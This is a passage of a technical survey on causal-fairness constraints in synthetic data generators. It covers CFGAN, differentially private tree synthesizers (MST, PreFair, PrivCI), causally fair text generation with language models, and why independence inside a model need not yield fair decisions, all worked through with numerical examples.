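Xu, Wu and colleagues tested CFGAN on a version of Adult with every column reduced to two values. The total effect of sex on income is the change in the probability of a high income when an intervention switches S. It fell from 0.194 in the real data to 0.010 in the generated data, which is well within their tolerance of 0.05 but isn't zero. This remaining effect shows the difference between a penalty and a cut. Classifiers trained on the generated data lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

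CFGAN can also target particular paths, such as those through marital status. The second generator then feeds the intervened value of S only into the edges on those paths and a fixed reference value into the others. DECAF performs the same operation with its fixed surrogate, but to remove an influence rather than measure it. Penalizing the measured influence in CFGAN reduced the effect through marital status from 0.175 to 0.003.

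### Structure and counterfactual fairness

Generators with one network per variable also suit counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether changing a person's S would change their prediction. These generators separate S from the noise, which stands for everything else about the person. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher, V and colleagues, 2025) uses such a generator. A network first infers noise values consistent with the person's record. The user then changes S and keeps the noise, and the generator recomputes the other features.

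As in CFGAN, the generator's structure only provides data for a comparison. Kher and colleagues train a predictor that still receives S and the features that depend on it, and they make it fairer by penalizing the distance between its predictions on real and counterfactual data.

Restricting the predictor to non-descendants of S gives a structural guarantee, and Xu, Wu and colleagues included an earlier method of this kind in their experiments. They measured the effect of sex on income in each of four groups defined by race and native country. With the earlier method, the effect was exactly zero in all four groups, while with CFGAN it ranged from −0.048 to 0.021. But the earlier method's accuracy was 76%, compared with 81% for CFGAN. Predicting the more common income class for everyone in the Adult dataset would also give about 76%.

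A second earlier method adds estimated noise terms to the predictor's inputs to recover some of that accuracy. In principle, these terms are also independent of S. In the experiment, its effects ranged from 0.106 to 0.216, about as large as in the real data. Xu, Wu and colleagues suspect that the method's linear model fitted the data badly, which would have left information about sex in the estimated noise.

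## Restricting which correlations a private synthesizer may learn

DECAF requires the builder to supply a graph before training starts. Marginals-based synthesizers, which many publishers use to protect privacy, instead learn a graph from the data while selecting which statistics to measure. A builder can impose a conditional independence on such a synthesizer by forbidding certain links while it learns the graph.

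### Measuring noisy counts and choosing a tree

A randomised algorithm M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set R of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

With ε = 1, one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Each measurement of the real data uses up part of the privacy budget, so a synthesizer has to limit its measurements.

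McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, present MST, a general version of the method with which they won a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A newer method, AIM, is now the state of the art according to Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, but the main fairness methods build on MST. It works as follows:

1. Count the values in each column separately and add random noise to the counts.
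2. Score every pair of columns by how strongly they depend on each other, and choose pairs that link all the columns into a tree.
3. Count the combinations of values for each chosen pair, again with noise.
4. Fit a graphical model to all the noisy counts.
5. Generate a synthetic table from the model.

The score for a pair is the total difference between its actual counts and the counts expected if the two columns were independent. In the hiring table, independence would mean that 45 men and 45 women held the qualification, but the actual numbers are 60 and 30. All four cells are off by 15, so the score is 60 (ignoring the noise from step 1). The score is 24 for sex and offer, and 79 for qualification and offer. Adding one person changes a score by at most 1, so a little randomness is enough to hide any individual's influence.

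To build the tree, MST uses a private version of Kruskal's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the highest-scoring pair that joins two unconnected groups of columns. With the hiring table, it would first link qualification and offer, then sex and qualification. The resulting tree, sex – qualification – offer, satisfies conditional parity even though MST doesn't enforce it. Golob and colleagues found something similar on the Adult dataset, where the private graphs had no direct edge from the sensitive attribute to income in any of 15 comparisons, although indirect paths often remained.

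The noisy counts can be negative or contradict each other. In an example from McKenna and colleagues with 1,000 census records, noise turned a count of 23 women in the labour force into −21. Two noisy tables also implied different numbers of people outside the labour force, 443 and 458. The fitted model replaced the negative count with 0 and the two conflicting totals with 437.

Many distributions can fit the measured counts equally well. MST uses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no dependence beyond what the measurements require. This distribution has one factor for each measured set of columns, so the tree above has the same form as the undirected graph S – A – Y. Therefore S ⊥ Y | A holds in the model, however noisy the counts were. The released table only approximates the model because it must contain whole records. MST keeps the discrepancy small by rounding the model's expected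 counts instead of sampling at random. In the census example, expected counts of 290.9, 436.9 and 254.6 became 291, 437 and 254, while a random sample gave 262, 468 and 252.

### Why later repair wastes budget

Without a fairness constraint, MST tends to reproduce the disparities in its training data. In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on tables from four private synthesizers and tested them on real records. Training on data from three of the synthesizers often made error rates more unequal between groups than training on real data did. Training on MST's data did not, but it didn't make them more equal either.

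A publisher could repair the table after generating it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi point out that this requires no additional privacy budget if the repair uses only the synthetic table, because nothing computed from a private output can weaken its guarantee. But the repair reduces accuracy. Suppose MST has chosen the tree education – sex – income, and the publisher then requires income to be independent of sex given education. The repair has to remove the link between sex and income, which MST used half of its pair-measurement budget to measure. MST never measured education and income together, so the repaired table contains little information about how one depends on the other. Measuring them now would require more budget.

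In *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, which presents a method called PrivCI, Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026) make this argument for imposing the constraint during the search. They add that a later repair does not account for the distortions the noise has already caused.

### PreFair's condition on the tree

PreFair, by Pujol and colleagues, was the first method to build a fairness requirement into this search. It adopts Salimi and colleagues' justifiable fairness, so every directed path from S to the outcome must pass through an admissible variable.

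The edges in MST's tree have no direction until the synthesizer generates data. It then draws one column, followed by each of the others given a neighbour that already has a value, so the directions depend on which column it starts with. Pujol and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold whichever way the edges point. A tree has exactly one path between any two columns, so this means that the path from sex to income must contain an admissible column.

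For trees, this condition also implies S ⊥ Y | A, because when data is generated outwards from one column, each column has at most one parent, so there are no colliders.

Pujol and colleagues prove that data sampled from a tree that meets this condition are justifiably fair, provided the sampling method preserves the tree's distribution. They also prove that such a tree always exists if at least one column is admissible. Finding the one with the highest total score is NP-hard, even without privacy, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem is hard because an inadmissible column can be on the same side of the admissible columns as S or as Y, and each placement restricts the others. The proof uses such placements to represent the true-or-false choices in 3-SAT, a standard logic problem.

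The exact version of PreFair searches through partial trees and discards any that contain a forbidden path. In the worst case it has to consider every possible tree, of which there are 125 for five columns and about 57 trillion for the 14 columns of Adult. It also needs a noisy score for every pair of columns, which leaves little of the privacy budget for each score, so it is guaranteed to find the best tree only when there is no noise. On Adult with ε = 10, its error on pairs of columns was up to 60% higher than MST's.

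The greedy version's only change to MST is to delete, before the search begins, every pair that links an outcome to a column that is neither admissible nor another outcome. Any path from sex to income must then pass through an admissible column. If every column is sensitive, admissible or an outcome, the greedy version finds the best tree when there is no noise. Otherwise it may miss the best tree, as in one five-column example from the paper, where its tree scores 24 and the best one scores 30.

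Both versions allow several outcomes in one table. This is useful under differential privacy because releasing a separate table for each outcome would use more of the privacy budget.

The next table compares the greedy version with MST at ε = 1. Pujol and colleagues trained neural networks on the synthetic tables and tested them on real data. The conditional gap is the average difference in positive predictions between groups with the same admissible values. All figures are percentages of MST's result.

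| | Error on pairs of columns | Accuracy | Parity gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 106% | 99.8% | 64% | 65% |
| COMPAS | 120% | 86% | 66% | 50% |
| Census KDD | 101% | 99.6% | 63% | 23% |

The conditional gaps shrink but don't disappear. In the greedy version, the outcome's only neighbours are admissible columns, so the best predictor would use only those columns and have no conditional gap. The remaining gaps must therefore come from imperfectly trained classifiers and chance variation in finite data.

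### PrivCI step by step

PrivCI checks each edge as the search proceeds, instead of deleting a fixed set of edges at the start. It first converts the budget into a quantity ρ that adds up exactly across steps:

ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))²

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, ρ is about 0.0118. PrivCI divides it into three equal parts, ρ′ = ρ/3.

1. The first part pays for the noisy counts of each column. With five columns, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 people.
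2. The second part pays for choosing the edges. A tree on d columns has d − 1 edges, and PrivCI draws them one at a time.
3. The third part pays for measuring the chosen pairs, with a standard deviation of about 23 people for five columns. PrivCI then fits a model and generates a table in the same way as MST.

To draw an edge, PrivCI uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for making private choices. It selects a pair with score q with probability proportional to

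exp(ε′ · q / 2), where ε′ = √(8ρ′ / (d − 1))

High-scoring pairs are more likely, but any permitted pair can win. Without this randomness, the choice of edges could reveal something about an individual.

Before each draw, PrivCI removes candidate pairs that would close a loop or join S to Y by a path that avoids A. To test a pair for such a path, it adds the pair to the current edges, deletes the admissible columns, and checks whether S and Y are connected. This check reads only the columns' roles and the edges already chosen, never the data, so it uses no privacy budget, as Golob and colleagues note about their own version.

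### A worked example with five columns

Suppose a small census table has sex as S, income as Y and education as the only admissible variable. Age and marital status are inadmissible. These are invented scores, in numbers of people:

| | Income | Education | Age | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 35 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Income | | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Education | | | 30 | 20 |
| Age | | | | 90 |

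First assume that PrivCI always draws the highest-scoring permitted pair.

1. It links age and marital status (90).
2. It links marital status and income (70). Sex has no edges yet, so this creates no forbidden path.
3. It refuses to link marital status and sex (60), because the path sex – marital status – income would avoid education.
4. It links education and income (50).
5. It skips age and income (40) and education and age (30), which would close loops, and refuses sex and income (35).
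6. It links education and sex (25), which completes the tree.

The result is sex – education – income – marital status – age, with a total score of 235. Without the check, MST would have linked sex to marital status instead of education, for a total of 270.

The exponential mechanism may draw the links in a different order. With the budget above, ε′ is about 0.089, so in the second draw the link from marital status to income is only 1.6 times as likely as the link from marital status to sex. If PrivCI draws the link to sex, it must then exclude any link from income to marital status or age. If it then draws the highest-scoring permitted link each time, the result is sex – marital status – age – education – income, with a total score of 230. In a table with ten times as many people and the same proportions, the link to income would be 84 times as likely as the link to sex.

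Always taking the highest score doesn't guarantee the best tree either. If education and sex scored 15 instead of 25, the first tree would total 225, but PrivCI would still choose it over the second.

Income is independent of sex given education in both trees, but the choice of tree affects the fairness of classifiers trained on the table. In the first tree, marital status is on the same side of education as income, so a classifier trained on the table will use it to predict income. Marital status is a proxy for sex among real people, so the predictions may still differ by sex among people with the same education, as in the chain S → B → Y. In the second tree, the best predictor uses education alone, so its predictions also satisfy conditional parity on real people. Greedy PreFair would choose the second tree because it never connects income directly to an inadmissible column. PrivCI can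 keep more of the information useful for predicting income, but its guarantee for downstream classifiers is weaker.

### Forests and denser graphs

A spanning tree can't encode demographic parity because it connects every pair of columns, so if no column is admissible, a path from S to Y is always open. The search has to stop one edge early and leave a forest, a set of separate trees. Columns in different trees are independent in the model. PreFair avoids the problem by requiring at least one admissible column, and Golob and colleagues cover demographic parity by forbidding every path from S to Y.

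PrivCI can always complete its tree if at least one column is admissible, because it can keep linking an admissible column to a column in another group until all the columns are connected. Such an edge never creates a path that avoids A.

If education weren't admissible in the example, PrivCI would add the same first three links but couldn't link sex to any other column. The forest would have sex on its own and the other four columns in a tree. This is equivalent to filling the sex column with random values. To protect the people a classifier is later used on, the builder would also have to separate income from every column that is related to sex in reality.

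Other synthesizers build denser graphs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, describes one called MWEM-PGM. In each round, it privately selects the pair of columns that the current model fits worst, measures that pair and refits the model. Pujol and colleagues argue that PreFair could extend to MWEM-PGM and to PrivBayes, which learns a directed graph, by changing only how these methods select their measurements.

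The path check also works on graphs with loops, but when a synthesizer measures three or more columns together, the check must treat all of them as linked to each other. For example, a joint count of sex, education and income includes the relation between sex and income at each level of education. Ghahramanpour and Milani leave graphs other than trees to future work.

### PrivCI's results on five datasets

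Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with greedy PreFair on five datasets at several privacy budgets. They trained logistic regressions on the synthetic data and tested them on held-out data. The table shows PrivCI's average result minus PreFair's. The equalised-odds column compares how much error rates differ between groups, so a negative number there means PrivCI was fairer. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

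| | Admissible columns | AUC | Equalised-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | occupation, education, weekly hours | 0.00 | +0.003 |
| COMPAS | age | +0.09* | +0.013 |
| Dutch Census | education | +0.04* | −0.022* |
| German Credit | loan duration and amount | +0.05* | −0.013 |
| Law School | admission test, undergraduate grades | +0.10* | −0.053* |

PrivCI's trees also had higher total scores on the four datasets where AUC improved, and its tables were closer to the real data by one of the two measures (Kullback–Leibler divergence). On Adult, the edges that PreFair deletes in advance weren't part of the best permitted tree, so deleting them didn't rule that tree out.

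Some of PrivCI's gain in AUC over PreFair on COMPAS may come from information that the fairness requirement was meant to exclude. PreFair can link reoffending only to age, while PrivCI can also link it to the number of prior offences, a strong predictor that is inadmissible in this experiment.

The significance tests typically used 25 paired results per dataset, from five folds of the same data at different budgets. These results aren't fully independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The gains of 0.09 and 0.10 are large enough that this is unlikely to matter much.

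Ghahramanpour and Milani also measured the remaining dependence between S and Y given A in the synthetic tables. Both methods reduced it substantially compared with MST, and they differed from each other by at most 0.0007, which was never significant. A similar result is expected because both methods impose the same independence on the model. The measurement doesn't show whether classifiers satisfy conditional parity on real people.

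Equalised odds improved significantly on only two of the five datasets. This is consistent with the other results because PrivCI makes the outcome independent of S among people with the same admissible values, while equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome, and neither condition implies the other.

The hiring table shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a classifier predicts an offer for everyone who holds the qualification and for nobody else. It treats equally qualified men and women identically, so it satisfies conditional parity exactly. Its error rates are nevertheless very different:

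| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 30 / 34 = 88% | 15 / 22 = 68% |
| False positive rate | 30 / 66 = 45% | 15 / 78 = 19% |

Men are more likely to hold the qualification, both among applicants who got offers and among those who didn't, so the classifier predicts offers for men more often in both groups. Enforcing S ⊥ Y | A more exactly in the synthetic table would not change these rates, because the hiring table already satisfies this condition.

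## Applying the requirement to text from a language model

MST, DECAF and FairPC generate tables, and the builder can find the part of each model that determines a given column. A language model has no separate conditional distribution for salary or education from which the builder could remove sex. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it, with the same weights whatever the subject. If it writes that a woman earns $52,000, every earlier word may have influenced the figure, including "she".

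Prompts also needn't follow causal order. A user might ask for a salary given a person's sex, or for the sex given the salary. In a single joint distribution, one correction would cover both cases, because if S ⊥ Y | Z then P(y | s, z) = P(y | z) and P(s | y, z) = P(s | z). But a language model's answers may not fit any single joint distribution. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under a true distribution, the probability of a text doesn't depend on the order in which the conditionals are multiplied. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested this on LLaDA-2.1-mini, which can fill in tokens in any order, and found that the probability of a fixed text varied between orders by a factor of about 1.6 per token. Removing the influence of sex on the model's salary predictions might therefore not change how it predicts sex from salary.

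### Separating real mechanisms from generated ones

A classifier adds one new mechanism, the rule that produces its prediction, and all the other columns in the data come from real people. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a language model can generate any attributes from any others, so it has its own version of every mechanism, such as how education depends on race. Plečko's framework sets each mechanism to either its real or its generated version and changes these settings one at a time.

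One example concerns race and monthly marijuana use in a US survey. Sex and age are background covariates, and education and income are mediators, meaning variables through which race can affect use. Plečko divides the difference in use between racial groups into three effects. The direct effect bypasses the mediators, the indirect effect passes through them, and the spurious effect comes from the association between race and the background covariates.

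In the first stage, the language model receives a real respondent's race, sex, age, education and income, and writes a short story that also mentions whether the person uses marijuana. A second model extracts the answer from the story. In the second stage, the language model receives only race, sex and age, so it makes up education and income as well. In the last stage, it makes up everything. The table shows the direct effect for Google's Gemma 3 27B, in percentage points with 95% intervals. A positive number means higher use among Black and Hispanic people than among white people.

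| Attributes that Gemma generates | Direct effect of race |
|---|---|
| None (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 |
| Marijuana use, education, income | +4.3 ± 2.9 |
| All | −1.0 ± 8.3 |

Gemma generates marijuana use in both the second and third rows, but the effect doesn't change sign until the third. This can happen because the racial difference in Gemma's answers varies with education and income, and the people it generates differ from the survey's respondents in both. Auditing only Gemma's answers about marijuana use would have missed the reversal. The last estimate is too uncertain to interpret.

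Plečko tested ten open-weight models on three surveys. Of the effects that disadvantage the protected group in reality, 7% to 44% changed direction and 15% to 44% became larger, depending on the model. A builder therefore can't assume that a language model's biases resemble those in real data, or that correcting one mechanism is enough.

### The five steps of Causally Fair Generation

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and imposes the requirement on a separate model of the population. Its method, CFG, draws a person's attributes from the population model and uses the language model only to write them up.

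In their main example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. The prompt asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment status and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education. CFG proceeds in five steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes in the prompt and marks each one as supplied or requested.
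2. CFG fits a model of the requested attributes, given the supplied ones, to survey data on the relevant population.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one. Proposals need checking. In a test with 12 reference graphs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reproduced the whole graph in 85% of trials, and the best open-weight model did so in 60%.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove. CFG adapts the survey data accordingly and fits the population model to the adapted data.
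5. CFG draws a record from this model and puts it in the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and CFG prompts it again if a value is missing or wrong.

The fourth step uses an earlier method called fairadapt, which changes the attributes in causal order while preserving each person's rank. Suppose a woman's salary is at the 70th percentile for women of her age, education and employment status. To remove the direct effect of sex, fairadapt gives her the salary at the 70th percentile for men with the same characteristics. This resembles fixing DECAF's surrogate at "man".

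### Business-necessity exceptions

The user can exempt some paths from removal. Okanović and colleagues call these exceptions business necessity, after the legal concept, and the variables that define them play the role of admissible variables. A directed path from S to an outcome may stay if it contains at least one such variable, which is also the rule in PreFair. If education is the only exception for salary, these paths stay:

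- sex → education → salary
- sex → education → employment → salary

The direct path from sex to salary goes, and so does sex → employment → salary.

Exempting the qualification would leave the original hiring table unchanged, because the table already satisfies conditional parity. With no exemptions, CFG would give women the men's qualification rate of 60% and therefore the men's offer rate of 34%.

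Some exceptions need a stronger assumption. Suppose the analyst exempts employment but not education. Education may then transmit the effect of sex through employment but not directly to salary. To calculate a woman's salary, CFG would need the education she has as a woman for the path through employment, and the education she would have had as a man for the direct path. Nobody in the data has both, so the analyst can't learn from the data alone how the two are related. CFG therefore assumes that people would keep their rank in education if their sex were different. This assumption isn't needed if, for every exempted variable, the analyst also exempts all its parents that S affects.

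The exceptions apply only to directed paths. Removing the association between sex and age is a separate choice, and CFG can only keep all the associations between sex and the background covariates or remove them all.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Let Z be the background covariates, Y the generated attributes taken together, and s₀ the reference value of S, such as "man". Theorem 1 covers the case in which the user removes all directed effects of S on Y, with no exceptions. Every mechanism for a generated attribute then receives s₀ instead of the person's own value, so for all s and z

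P_fair(y | s, z) = P_real(y | s₀, z)

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so S ⊥ Y | Z holds in the adapted population. The proof assumes that the causal graph is correct and that no unrecorded factor influences both S and a generated attribute.

This requirement is independence given the background covariates Z, not demographic parity. If a user asks for stories about older women and younger men, salaries in the stories can still differ by sex because they depend on age. If the user supplies S independently of Z, however, S is independent of Z and Y together. CFG can't ensure that S and Z are independent because the user controls the prompts.

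For prompts that supply the other attributes and ask for S, the theorem gives

P_fair(s | z, y) = P_real(s | z)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of s given z and y is proportional to P_real(s | z) · P_real(y | s₀, z), and the second factor is the same for every s, so it cancels. Suppose the prompt describes a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000. If age is the only background covariate, CFG samples the sex from the proportions of men and women among 40-year-olds, and a different salary would not change the probabilities. The result holds for any supplied values, even unrealistic ones. But CFG must adapt the population before conditioning on the salary, because salary is evidence of sex in the original data.

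A prompt may also supply sex, age and education and ask only for employment and salary. If the education comes from a real person, it may already reflect an effect of sex. Okanović and colleagues suggest replacing the education value with its adapted value, which means overriding what the user wrote. Without this replacement, the finished record mixes real and adapted attributes and doesn't follow the adapted distribution.

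The theorem doesn't cover business-necessity exceptions, but similar reasoning applies when education is the only exception. The mechanisms for employment and salary still receive s₀, while education keeps its real dependence on sex. Employment and salary are then independent of sex given education and the background covariates, which is a form of conditional parity.

### The evaluation and what it left out

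Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. Their datasets were three US surveys from 2023, on drug use, health and employment, and a synthetic population with known causal effects. The sensitive attribute was race in the drug use and health surveys, and sex in the employment survey and the synthetic population. For each combination of model, dataset and setting, CFG generated 8,192 stories, and Qwen3.8-27B then extracted the attributes from them.

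They first checked whether the stories reproduced the disparities in the data with nothing removed. For the final outcomes, such as salary or diabetes, Llama 3-8B with an ordinary prompt missed the real group difference by 4.1 percentage points on average. Putting the survey's probabilities in the prompt and letting Llama choose the values increased the error to 12.4 points. With CFG, the error was 0.6 points, which supports drawing the values outside the language model.

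The next table shows the average size of the group difference before and after removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. An intermediate outcome is one that can affect a later attribute, as income can affect drug use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outcomes | 8.65 | 0.64 |
| Final outcomes | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Employment, with prompts that ask for sex | 8.44 | 0.97 |
| Salary, with education exempt | 9.27 | 4.15 |

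The 95% interval for the remaining difference included zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered five combinations of dataset and outcome for each model. These tests went further than Theorem 1, because removing the spurious effect also changes the background covariates. Small differences are still possible, because with 8,192 stories, the interval for an outcome with a rate near 50% extends at least about 2 percentage points either side of the estimate. Each experiment also used only one generation run.

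A difference should remain in the last row because the analyst chose to keep the effect through education. But that exception doesn't cover the direct effect of sex on salary. When the researchers tried to remove only that direct effect, it fell from 6.65 to 2.25 points instead of to about zero.

Results were similar across the four language models, as one would expect when the model doesn't choose the attributes. The extracted values matched the sampled ones in 98.7% to nearly 100% of cases. The evaluation therefore mainly tested the population model and whether the language models copied its values correctly.

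It did not measure stereotyped wording, tone or details outside the record. In one published story, with all effects on salary removed, Martha is in her sixties or early seventies, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. The language model added that she is a library assistant who enjoys gardening. Neither detail was in the sampled record, so CFG did nothing to stop the model from giving men different jobs and hobbies. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the measured effects doesn't guarantee stories free of stereotypes.

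### How far this is structural encoding

CFG's complete process has the factorisation

P(s, z, y, text) = P(s, z) · P_fair(y | s, z) · P_LM(text | s, z, y)

If S ⊥ Y | Z holds in the second factor, it also holds for the sampled records, whatever the language model's weights are. The third factor is unrestricted, so the text can still depend on S in any way that does not change the stated attributes.

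The second factor is also weaker than a true structural constraint. Theorem 1 describes the exact adapted distribution, but CFG samples from an estimate that still takes S as an input. Estimation error can therefore bring back a small dependence. When the user removes all directed effects, a builder could prevent this by fitting Y to Z alone. The independence would then hold for any fitted values, as in the five-number hiring model.

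CFG suits invented profiles, where a population model can supply the facts. It helps little when a language model assesses a real applicant's CV, because the judgement then comes from the unchanged network.

### Constraints inside the network

Inside a language model, the closest counterpart to cutting an edge is an attention mask. The model takes information from earlier tokens through attention, and a mask sets the attention weight on chosen tokens to zero. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to make a model's answer depend on the instruction only through its written reasoning. The target is the conditional independence answer ⊥ instruction | reasoning, though the purpose is faithful reasoning rather than fairness.

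The mask removes the direct connection, but it doesn't guarantee this independence. The model reads the instruction while it writes the reasoning, so its internal states at those tokens can carry information that the written words don't contain. Similarly, if a builder hid the word "female" from the tokens that state a salary, information about it could still reach them through any token in between. *ViD* (2026) also treats attention masks as deleted edges, to reduce gender bias in models that process images and text.

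Removing the sensitive words from the prompt closes this route. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model sends a redacted prompt to a copy of itself, so the redacted attributes can't affect the copy's answer. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the original and redacted prompts in parallel and combine their scores for the next token:

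combined score = (1 − λ) · original score + λ · redacted score

With λ = 1, the method uses only the redacted prompt. With any smaller λ, the sensitive words can still influence the output. The paper's formal guarantee covers how often a set of permitted tokens contains the correct next token, but it does not cover independence from S.

Redacting a protected attribute from text gives fairness through unawareness, so proxies for the attribute remain. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names and other direct signals from CVs and found that models could still infer race from a college such as Morehouse, whose students are mostly Black. Instructions not to discriminate also failed once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.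 Karvonen and Marks instead edited the network's internal activations. They found the direction separating two groups' average activations and moved every activation to the midpoint along it. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, but it controls only one direction per attribute in each layer, and other directions may still carry information about the attribute.

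Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to remove all information about S from a language model's representation of a text. An encoder produces a new representation, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the new representation and S. They prove that if the new representation is independent of S and the reconstruction is perfect, the new representation keeps everything except the information about S. But they use a penalty during training to encourage independence, and state that training may not satisfy these conditions.

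Work on language models that generate tables also relies on prompts and training objectives. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes FairCauseSyn, which uses prompts to add causal fairness constraints to the generation process, and UDF-DPO, which adds a debiasing objective to training. Neither method builds the fairness requirement into the model's structure.

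## Why a decision can be unfair when the model's independence holds

When a builder makes a latent fair decision D_f independent of S, the independence holds in the model's distribution. A firm's decisions can still be unequal because of what it enters about each applicant, how it turns the model's output into an offer, or differences between its real applicants and the model's distribution.

### The averaging identity

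FairPC scores an applicant from group s with features x by computing P(D_f = 1 | x, s). To get the group's average score, weight each score by how common those features are in the group:

Σₓ P(D_f = 1 | x, s) · P(x | s) = P(D_f = 1 | s) = P(D_f = 1)

Each term in the sum equals P(D_f = 1, x | s), so adding over all x gives P(D_f = 1 | s). This step holds for any distribution. The last equality uses D_f ⊥ S to remove s, so both groups have the same average score. If the model instead has D_f ⊥ S | A, the same argument gives equal averages among people with the same values of the admissible variables A.

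The user can leave features out of the query, as long as they leave out the same ones for everyone, because x can stand for any subset of the features. But the query must include s, and the weights P(x | s) must come from the model that computes the scores. The identity doesn't determine how the scores are spread around their average.

Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and half of each sex deserve an offer (D_f = 1). The only feature is a qualification. Among men (S = 0), 90% of the deserving and 30% of the undeserving hold it. Among women (S = 1), the figures are 60% and 20%. Bayes' rule gives these scores:

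| | Qualified men | Unqualified men | Qualified women | Unqualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their sex | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Score, sex included | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Score, sex left out | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With sex included, the average score is 0.50 for both men (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125) and women (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33), as the identity requires.

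### Turning scores into decisions

If the firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. The average scores were equal because unqualified women score higher than unqualified men (0.33 versus 0.125), which offsets there being fewer qualified women. That difference doesn't affect the offers because both scores are below 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 reverses the gap, because the firm then accepts every woman and 60% of the men.

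Choi and colleagues define demographic parity for a probabilistic classifier as equal average scores across groups, so their guarantee doesn't cover decisions made by applying a threshold to the scores. Parity at every threshold requires the scores to have the same distribution in each group, as they do under Proposition 1 after the edge cuts for demographic parity.

The firm could keep parity by holding a lottery in which each applicant's score is their chance of an offer. It would then accept half of each sex on average, but its decisions would agree with D_f for only 64% of applicants, compared with 75% with the 0.5 threshold.

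Accepting the highest-scoring half of each sex does better, at 71%. Out of 100 men and 100 women, the firm would accept 50 of the 60 qualified men, all 40 qualified women and 10 of the 60 unqualified women. But it would have to defend accepting those ten unqualified women to the ten qualified men it refused.

### Leaving S out of the query

Choi and colleagues allow predictions from any subset of the features and S. If the firm leaves out sex, the model averages over the two sexes. Every unqualified applicant then scores 0.25. The average score becomes 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 for men and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 for women.

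No useful score based on the qualification alone can restore parity. If u is the score for qualified applicants and v the score for unqualified ones, equal averages require

0.6u + 0.4v = 0.4u + 0.6v

so u = v, and everyone gets the same score. With more features, a rule without S might offset a difference in one feature against a difference in another. But the builder would have to train it to do so, because D_f ⊥ S doesn't ensure it.

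A synthetic table with D_f as its label has the same problem. A classifier trained on the table without the S column would learn the scores 0.75 and 0.25, and the averages would again be 0.55 and 0.45.

In this example, with a threshold of 0.5, the firm accepts the qualified applicants and refuses the rest whether or not it enters their sex into the model.

### Fitting the features badly

The identity uses the model's P(x | s), while the average score among real applicants depends on how common each feature is among them. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses S and one yes-or-no feature X. In their example, the model wrongly assumes that X is evenly split in both groups.

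| | S = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score when X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Score when X = 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share with X = 1, wrong model | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, wrong model | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share with X = 1, data | 70% | 40% |
| Average score, data | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A builder who checked parity within the wrong model would find none of the 13-point gap.

Total variation distance limits how large such a gap can be. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing the model's features with real ones can't change a group's average score by more than the distance between the two feature distributions for that group. In the example, the distances are 0.2 for S = 1 and 0.1 for S = 0, so the gap could be at most 0.3. The actual gap is smaller because the scores don't span the full range from 0 to 1.

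This is why Choi and colleagues judge a fair model partly by its likelihood. But a model can have a high average likelihood and still fit a small group badly. If the group S = 1 made up 5% of the records, the error in its distribution of X would lower the average log-likelihood by only about 0.004 per record. FairPC's advantage on COMPAS over the circuit without a hidden label is about the same size. A builder who relies on the identity should therefore check the fit within each group.

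### Using S at decision time and the law

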